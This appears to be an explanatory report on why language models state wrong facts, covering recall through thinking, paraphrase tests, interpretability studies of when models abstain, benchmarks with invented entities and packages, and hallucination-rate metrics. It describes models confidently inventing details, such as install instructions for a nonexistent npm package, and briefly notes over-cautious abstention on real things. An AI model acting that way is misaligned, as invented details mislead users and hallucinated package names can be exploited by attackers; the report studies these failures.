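A question about a band's first gig doesn't seem to need reasoning. Thinking might help with such questions just by making a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues rule this out as the main explanation for models trained to think, because thinking made those models right more consistently. With thinking, the Gemma models, which thought only because they were prompted to, gave at least one right answer more often but were right less consistently.

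Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two ways thinking helps. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler contains no information, yet accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the simpler EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. The benefit eventually stopped growing, and on SimpleQA-Verified it shrank when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

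The content of the thinking helps too. Gemini answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. When it was allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts it had listed, except the one that revealed the answer, and it was right again. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling the first nine kings seems to have made the tenth easier to recall.

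A model may invent the facts it lists. Gekhman and colleagues checked each listed fact with a version of Gemini that could search the web. On EntityQuestions, final answers were right 71.1% of the time when all the listed facts were true and 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

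Models may not yet use thinking to recall facts as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that four models trained to reason don't do their best thinking on recall questions by default. Further training that rewarded correct answers helped.

### Asking the same question another way

Rewording a question can also reveal a stored fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, base a *re-elicitation test* on this. They ask a question again with different wordings, different instructions and different sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each token. None of these changes may add a hint. If c₀ is the original prompt and V is the set of alternatives, a question that the model gets right at c₀ needs no further label. Any other question gets one of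 three:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one response in V is correct.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no response is correct, and at least one expresses doubt or abstains.
- **Confabulation:** every response is wrong, and none expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. The question is so similar to the familiar story that they give the familiar answer. "Confabulation" originally meant the false accounts that patients with brain damage sincerely give to fill gaps in their memory.

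Kim and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia questions and up to 30 paraphrases of each. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With ten paraphrases, 62% of the questions that needed a label were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty.

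This is compatible with WikiProfile, where changing the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, which can stay the same even if a model gets different questions right under each wording. Kim and colleagues looked for at least one success on each question. For a typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama.

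When Kim and colleagues added a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. They don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination, but they give a question the "expressed uncertainty" label even if the model answered the original prompt confidently and expressed doubt only when asked in another way. Someone who saw only the original answer would still have received a confident error.

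The researchers then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions, not the rewordings or the labels. The table gives average results for the seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty. "Missed" is the share of errors that a method failed to flag, and "corrected" is the share of flagged errors that it fixed.

| Label | Missed | Corrected | Missed, labels with "I don't know" prompt | Corrected, labels with "I don't know" prompt |
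|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 29.5% | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 3.9% | 50.4% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 0.0% | 30.8% | 0.4% |

The difference in correction is large and held for both models. The 50.4% is less certain, because few confabulations remained once the model had a chance to abstain and the methods varied widely. Of the 14 methods, only those that bring in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, and that share was only about 20%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't contain the fact the model needed. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal states were best at detecting confabulations, and those that look for doubt in the wording were worst.

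### Right answers inside a model that answers wrongly

A model's internal states might contain evidence of a stored fact even when no rewording of the question brings it out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in three older open-weight models. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer was right. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score based on the model's output probabilities. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared among the 1,000, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the list.

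Ranking a right answer someone else supplied is closer to recognition than to recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) instead looked at the moment just before a model starts its answer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers and, after the last one, turns its internal state into a score for every possible token. A method called the *logit lens* applies this final step to an earlier layer to show which tokens would have scored highest there.

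Ruscio and Thompson gave 500 questions to each of eight models with between one and eight billion parameters, another word for weights. They examined the cases in which the first token of the right answer didn't come out on top. They counted that token as readable if, in the middle layers, it beat up to eight decoys taken from answers to similar questions. By the logit lens, it was readable in 23–42% of failures, depending on the model. Two other decoding methods gave 33–43% and 27–31%. A control trained on random labels still gave 10–15%, about what chance would produce with eight decoys, so only the excess over this is evidence of a stored answer. All three methods agreed on just 10–16% of failures. (These are revised figures. An error in the code had distorted an earlier version.)

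Their explanation is that the right token can have some support but still not be selected, because another token has a higher final score. Common tokens tend to start with an advantage. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average state across all the questions already favoured the wrong token. But removing the component linked to token frequency put the right token first in only 2–5% of failures, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

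Raising support for the right token to the level typical of successful answers made it rank first in 83–92% of failures, while an equally large random change had almost no effect. The full answer was right in only 31–38% of the treated cases, because a correct first token can still lead to the wrong name. Readable answers were no easier to recover than unreadable ones, which is evidence against seeing them as near misses. Raising support this way can't be used to correct errors in practice, because it requires knowing the answer.

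Another of their experiments connects these internal states to the effect of rewording. Each model had between 18 and 45 questions that it answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another. Copying the internal state from the successful prompt into the model's later layers as it processed the failed prompt made the right token the top prediction in 56–89% of cases. Copying the state from a different question did so in at most 12%. The successful format had evidently brought out information about that particular fact.

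### What the tests can mistake for storage

Models are unusually likely to encode facts from Wikipedia, because many websites copy or paraphrase its articles and developers value it as training text. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models too. Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile come from public articles. The finding that leading models encode 95–98% of these facts is therefore weak evidence of how many they encode from a local newspaper or a company's records.

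A model can also complete a passage without having stored the fact. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed passages from a model's training text and found that the model could still complete some of them word for word. Their examples include a calendar and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. In a replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the passages a small model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

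Such texts are much more predictable than the name of a bassist. Calderon and colleagues also screened out facts that were easy to guess, and the leading models' encoding rates stayed high even when the researchers required a grade above 0.99. Lucky guesses would rarely be that consistent, but confident inferences could be. The encoding questions come with a median of about 100 words of context and the recall questions with almost none, so some apparent recall failures may come from the loss of helpful clues. Thinking works better for encoded facts, but this doesn't settle whether the model stored or inferred them, because a fact that is easy to infer would be easier in both tests.

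Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the information in the question constant. They checked that their paraphrases didn't, on average, make the right answer more probable. But their labels depend on which rewordings they tried. Trying another rewording can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so they treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how many facts are out of reach.

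More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. If it doesn't know the month in which something happened, ten independent guesses will include the right one 58% of the time, and the test will then count the fact as accessible. For the day and month together, the chance is only about 3%. The test is therefore more reliable for details with many possible values, and requiring several correct answers instead of one would make it more reliable still.

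### How far this changes the account based on rarity

The singleton theorem sets a minimum error rate that holds even for a model that recalls everything it has read. Errors on facts that a model has stored but can't recall add to that minimum.

The 2023 finding that models do worse on less popular subjects still holds, but for large models and rare, publicly documented facts, it is no longer good evidence that the facts are missing from the model. For about 40% of the rare facts in WikiProfile, Gemini 3 Pro without thinking fails to show that it both encodes and knows the fact, compared with 16% of the popular ones. Only about a fifth of that difference comes from facts it hasn't encoded. The rest comes from recall, although some of these failures may reflect a missing reverse link.

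The original account is still the better explanation for errors about a private person's birthday or a figure in an obscure report, because the model may never have stored those facts. Citations, whose errors the singleton rate couldn't explain, may be a mixed case. Failed recall could plausibly explain some invented references, but neither Calderon's group nor Kim's group gives separate results for references.

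## How a model judges whether it knows an answer

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt told it to respond only if it knew. Unsurprisingly, it didn't know this private detail, which explains why the dates were wrong but not why it gave any date at all. To abstain at the right times, a model must be able to judge whether it knows a fact, which is a separate ability from knowing the fact.

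"Judging" here means that some part of the model's processing affects whether it answers or abstains, and that this part tracks, well or badly, whether the model has the fact. This needn't involve awareness. If the model underestimates its knowledge, it withholds an answer it could have given, and if it overestimates its knowledge, it gives a wrong detail with no sign of doubt.

### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

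The most detailed account of this process is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku using 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others. The map describes the second network, so they checked it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

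One of their prompts concerned Michael Batkin, a name that Haiku doesn't recognise. When Haiku simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When the researchers put the same question to Haiku as an assistant, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. They traced the difference as follows:

1. Features that respond to almost any conversation with the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
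2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. Features related to sport push Haiku towards naming one, but the push to decline is stronger.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the two groups that favour declining, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

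If this account is right, activating the "known answer" features should make Haiku answer a question it would otherwise decline. With those features turned up, Haiku did answer the question about Batkin, naming a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning them down in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". But turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

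The researchers also examined an error that they hadn't induced. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Haiku declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known" features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer the question about Karpathy too.

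Their explanation is that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this was enough to override the default even though recognising the name didn't give it the title of a paper. Familiarity with a person is reasonable evidence of knowing what made them famous, such as Jordan's sport, but much weaker evidence of knowing the title of something they wrote. This could help explain why models invent references for prominent researchers, whose names appear often in training text.

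Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says these misfires occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy case doesn't quite fit, because Haiku named a paper from the right field. Haiku may even have stored one of Karpathy's real papers and failed to recall it, and a single wrong answer can't rule that out.

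The method has other limits. It gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. Their maps don't explain what determines which information the model's attention moves between tokens. They also had to change features by much more than the features naturally vary to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. They leave open whether Haiku tracks its own knowledge or only guesses from the name what it's likely to know. Haiku is also two years old, and they expected that more advanced models might judge their knowledge in more sophisticated ways.

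### Similar signals in other models

A few months before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found related features in three small open-weight models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One feature was active for known items of all four types, and another for unknown ones. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, for example, the first responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the second to the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

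Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers found these features in the pretrained version of Gemma, but the features also affected refusals in the chat version. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a familiarity signal that post-training connects to refusal.

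A signal that detects unfamiliar things may not help stop a model from inventing answers about them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about fictional things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, a simple classifier could separate the two groups perfectly using the model's internal states. But pushing those states along the average difference between the groups made the model invent more answers. A push based on cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" worked better, cutting invented answers from about 70% to 40%. A plausible name might be harder to detect than "Norlandia", which looks made up, although the internal states also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly.

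Ferrando's group got much stronger effects from the same model, perhaps because they intervened in its middle layers with a change about twice the size of the internal state. Galeone's group amplified a similar feature in a late layer and saw no change in refusals.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point at which doubt loses out, using ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model produced its first token, they calculated

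Δ = (highest score of any token that would begin an answer) − (highest score of any token that would begin an abstention)

The sign of Δ predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. For questions without an answer, Δ still favoured answering 27% of the time. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small classifier that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ did. The models therefore contained useful information that their behaviour didn't reflect.

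Haiku abstains by default unless recognition overrides that default, whereas in these models the tendency to answer develops first and the tendency to abstain must then exceed it. This contrast may reflect differences between the models, but the questions also differed. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage, and they excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. Their findings may not apply when a model is asked for an obscure date it has never learned.

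Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects, using 15 types of question, such as which instrument a person played. For some types, a simple linear calculation on the model's representation of the subject approximates the answer well. This calculation produces an answer for any subject, including one the model has never encountered. The models invented answers more often for these types, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The researchers note that this result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it.

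Outsiders can't inspect the internal states of most leading commercial models, so the evidence on those models comes from their behaviour. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports more favourable results from pairs of names of which a model knew only one. Even when more models in a panel of 36 recognised the unknown name than the known one, the model claimed to know the unknown name in at most 9% of its verdicts. It abstained in 35–64% of these cases, compared with 10–20% when the name it knew was also the more widely recognised one.

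Fame alone therefore doesn't override a model's judgment, which agrees with what Hu and colleagues found for pairs of scientists. But recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person, so a model could pass both tests and still credit Karpathy with the wrong paper.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Questions about invented things isolate a model's judgment of whether it knows an answer, because it has nothing to recall. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 terms and names, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones and discarding any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They tested 23 models, six of them on the full set, and counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

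The table gives the share of questions about invented events, works and places that five of the models failed to abstain on.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |

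When asked directly whether an invented thing existed, GPT-OSS almost always avoided confirming that it did, yet it answered most questions about where the thing was. Gemma 3 also answered a question of this kind, placing the "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. So a model may be able to judge correctly whether something exists when asked, but fail to apply that judgment when the question assumes it does.

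A low figure can also reflect general caution. Llama 3.1 8B, which had some of the lowest figures, also abstained relatively often when asked about common things that do exist. An abstention can also contain false information about something else, as Jung and Gonen found in 11 of the 64 they checked by hand.

The invented names are useful mainly because models respond to them much as they do to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented things correlated at 0.78 with those for rare things, but only 0.31 with those for common things. A few of the "invented" things may be real, since a web search found 4.6% of those checked, but removing them didn't change the findings. The models answered without searching the web. Jung and Gonen observed that search often helps chatbots abstain, though it may help less with rare terms that return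 a few results.

Programming offers a similar test. In *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026), Dasu, Kundu and Tan gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that they couldn't properly fulfil as written. Some involved packages, which are reusable software that programmers install by name. The models treated invented but plausible packages, supposedly from npm, the main JavaScript registry, as real 94% of the time. They made things up only 14% of the time when a request contained a misspelling of a real package's name.

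Sixteen of the 17 models treated one invented package, "dotenv-vault-lite", as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip for it. Attackers can exploit such errors by registering a package name that models tend to invent, so that anyone who follows the instructions installs the attacker's code.

A misspelling is visible in the request itself, but a well-formed name looks the same whether or not anyone has published a package under it. To catch a name with no package behind it, the model has to treat its lack of information about the package as a warning. The gap between 94% and 14% probably exaggerates this difference, because a model passed the test if it used the correct spelling of a misspelled name, which it could do without judging what it knew.

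Larger models improved much more on requests for things that theory rules out than on requests involving plausible but nonexistent packages and software features. From the smallest group of models to the largest, the failure rate fell from 84% to 32% for theoretical impossibilities, such as an algorithm that would break a mathematical limit, but only from 88% to 61% for the plausible packages and features. Theorems are public knowledge that a larger model can learn, but few texts list packages that don't exist.

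The models wrongly declined only one of 1,547 requests that they could have fulfilled, so the need to protect their performance on ordinary tasks wasn't why they avoided refusals. In 19% of all the failures, the model judged the request at least partly correctly, warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway.

The wording of the request seemed to matter too. Models failed on 64% of requests presented as work on internal documentation and 43% of those presented as coming from someone learning the language, but each request appeared in only one wording. The absolute rates depend on the researchers' choice of prompts, and the study didn't include closed commercial models.

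### What fine-tuning teaches about unfamiliar facts

Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but it can also teach it to answer anyway. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on sets of questions and answers, varying the share of answers the model hadn't already known. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, its errors on questions about facts it had already known increased roughly linearly. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm.

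One explanation is that this training rewards the model for giving a specific answer when its internal signals indicate that it doesn't have one. In work from the same year, Katie Kang and colleagues found evidence that models' responses to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers that fine-tuning had paired with unfamiliar examples. If those examples taught the model to reply "I don't know", it became more likely to abstain. Unfamiliar questions in the training data are therefore not harmful in themselves.

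Studies of internal features suggest that pretraining might already supply a signal of familiarity, in which case fine-tuning only has to change what the model does with it. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers reported that adding examples of refusals improved factuality. Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma's post-training barely changed the angle between their direction for detecting invented things and their direction for refusing. This supports the idea that the signals come from pretraining, but it doesn't explain how post-training changes their use.

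Extra training in a specialist field doesn't reliably make a model better at judging whether it knows an answer. Jung and Gonen compared three specialist models with general ones by asking about invented medical and legal terms. Google's MedGemma failed to abstain on 47% of questions, compared with 90% for the general Gemma model. The other two specialist models did worse than their general counterparts: BioMistral, a medical model, failed to abstain on 76% against 67%, and SaulLM, a legal model, on 90% against 64%. These models differ in more than the number of unfamiliar facts in their training, so the results don't directly test the 2024 finding. But they show that a model can be more willing to explain nonexistent specialist terms after specialist training.

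### Three measures of confidence

People who use a model usually can't see its internal features, but they can estimate its confidence in other ways. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. *Stated confidence* is the figure or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is. *Agreement* is the share of its answers that have the same meaning when it is asked the same question several times.

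Suppose someone asks a model where a little-known Finnish composer was born. The right answer is Turku, but the model always answers Helsinki. It writes "Helsinki" 50% of the time, "In Helsinki" 30% and "Helsinki, Finland" 20%. This time it writes "Helsinki, Finland" and, when asked how confident it is, gives 70%.

| Measure | Confidence | What lowers or raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 20% | The model could have worded the same answer in other ways |
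| Stated confidence | 70% | The model generates this figure as further text |
| Agreement | 100% | Every repeated answer names Helsinki |

The three measures disagree because they measure different things. The highest is the most misleading here, because the model may never have learned where the composer was born and may just have a strong tendency to name the capital. Looking only at the token for the city would raise the first figure to 70%, because the other 30% of answers begin with "In".

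*Semantic entropy* is a refinement of agreement that ignores differences in wording. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations. Their method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that imply one another. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of probability in each group, the semantic entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if all the answers have the same meaning, and it rises as they spread across more meanings. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai are all different, so each forms its own group. With a share of one third for each group, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. The method would rightly flag them. For the composer, the entropy of the three *wordings* is about 1.03, but they all belong to one group, so the semantic entropy is 0 and the method misses the error.

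The weakness is inherent because the method measures whether the answers vary, not whether they're true. A model can repeat a wrong answer because one guess is much more likely than the rest, because its training text repeated a mistake, or because the question triggers a familiar association. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and acknowledged that it doesn't cover systematic ones. (They call the arbitrary errors "confabulations", a word used differently in this report.) Taking more samples gives a better estimate of the variation but doesn't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

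The method can also flag correct answers. If a model names a different real paper by Karpathy each time, its answers fall into separate groups and the entropy is high. The method works best when a question has a single right answer and a model that doesn't know it would give varied guesses, as with a birthday.

Nguyen and colleagues found that semantic entropy was poor at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its average score for each model ranged from 0.42 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence about how well it detects wrong details, because a model that replies "I don't know" every time has low semantic entropy, just like one that gives the same answer every time.

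Rewording the question can expose semantic illusions that repeated sampling misses. Rewording can't correct a confabulation, but the confabulation may still show up as several different wrong answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer each time, comparing its answers can't show whether it knows the fact. Catching the error then requires a source outside the model's answers, such as a package registry or a composer's birth record.

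## How often current models state wrong details

Some wrong answers can only be caught by checking them against an outside source. A benchmark provides a list of questions with answers that its makers have already checked. Turning the results into a rate is harder, because a model can be right, be wrong or abstain, and benchmarks weigh these outcomes differently.

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 40. Model B gets 50 right and 50 wrong.

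| Measure | What it counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 50% |
| Error share | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Precision | Right answers as a share of questions attempted | 67% | 50% |
| F-score | The harmonic mean of accuracy and precision | 50% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | 33% | 100% |
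| Net score | Right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions | 20 | 0 |

Model B has the better accuracy, Model A has the better net score, and their F-scores are equal. Half of Model B's answers are right, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it gave a wrong answer whenever it failed to give the right one.

### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

In 2024, Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single, indisputable answer. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers collected questions that were difficult for GPT-4, so a model's error rate will usually be much higher on SimpleQA than on the questions people ordinarily ask.

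In 2025, researchers at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original SimpleQA. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, and dealt with reference answers that were wrong or that sources disagreed about. Gekhman and colleagues used this set in their experiments on thinking.

### AA-Omniscience

The most useful current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The answers are short and exact, such as dates, names and numbers, so the benchmark tests almost only details. Models can't search the web or use other tools. They are told to give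 just the answer, and that admitting they don't know is better than getting it wrong.

A grading model then sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

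accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Artificial Analysis used to call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstained every time would score 0. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, that score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in November 2025.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced this version with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed 600 questions that it had already published and others that had become too easy to separate the leading models. It also added new questions and revised some existing ones that were ambiguous or contained errors.

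Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. If Artificial Analysis drops 20 of the questions the model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because the formula doesn't count right answers. The other changes in v1.1 could raise or lower the hallucination rate, and the company warns against comparing scores directly across versions.

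The grading isn't perfect either. The original instructions to the grading model require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. Another rejects "1.5" for a software package's version number because the reference answer is "1.5.0". Jackson and colleagues chose the grading model that agreed best with human graders, and v1.1 uses a newer one, but the choice of grading model can't correct a faulty reference answer.

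Such faults distort the hallucination rate most for the best models. If a model knew every answer on a test where 2% of the reference answers were wrong, its accuracy would be 98%, but its hallucination rate would be 100%, because the grader would mark all its remaining responses as incorrect.

### What a hallucination rate of 57% means

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between these figures gives its error share:

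wrong answers = 79% − 67% = 12% of all questions

hallucination rate = 12 / (100 − 79) = 12/21, or about 57%

Fable got 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and the other nine responses were abstentions or partially correct answers. If we leave out those nine, about 13% of its answers were wrong. The hallucination rate of 57% is higher because it covers only the 21 questions that Fable didn't get right. Because the published scores are rounded, that rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

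The method closely reproduces a published rate. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8 in November 2025, which implies that 31% of its responses were wrong and that its hallucination rate was about 49%. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives 48%, and rounding can explain the difference. In April 2026, the *AA-Omniscience* page showed an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which implies that 37% of its responses were wrong and that its hallucination rate was 86%.

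### Why the most accurate model can guess more

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on v1.1, at about 4% each. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon's rate is the lowest of any model with an accuracy of at least 45%, so Carbon's own accuracy is at least 45%. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon can't have scored more than 64. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, that limits its accuracy to about 66%. The same upper limit applies to Argon.

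Voss's article also says that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which is a common misreading. The 4.2% counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions that Carbon failed to answer correctly. Wrong answers make up between 1.4% and 2.3% of all questions. For every 1,000 questions, Fable gives about 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones, while Carbon gives between 450 and 660 right answers and 14 to 23 wrong ones.

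Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Fable comes out ahead. Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index instead gives accuracy twice as much weight as the share of non-correct responses that aren't wrong answers. Under that formula, Carbon would beat Fable 5.2 if Carbon's accuracy were above about 53%. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on this part of the index in October, before Fable 5.2 came out.

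Accuracy depends on how many facts a model has stored and can recall. The hallucination rate depends on whether the model answers the remaining questions wrongly or abstains, so a model that has stored very few facts can still have a low rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Such a small model is unlikely to have stored many specialist facts, so it probably abstained on nearly every question.

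A model with a low hallucination rate can still be wrong more often than right. Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest at the time. That 26% applies to the 84% of questions Haiku didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and right answers to 16%.

A model's accuracy also affects its hallucination rate arithmetically. Fable answers 12% of questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of 57%. The same share of wrong answers would give a model with Haiku's accuracy a rate of only 14%, because there would be four times as many questions it didn't answer correctly. The questions a very accurate model fails to answer correctly are also likely to be the hardest in the set. None of this explains why Carbon abstains so much more than Fable. That difference probably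 has more to do with how each company trains its models.

### The trend since November 2025

When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, and only two other models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero. Every other model was wrong at least as often as it was right. The table shows four models from then until now. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

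| Date | Version | Model | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | v1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 49% |
| April 2026 | v1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| September 2026 | v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| December 2026 | v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

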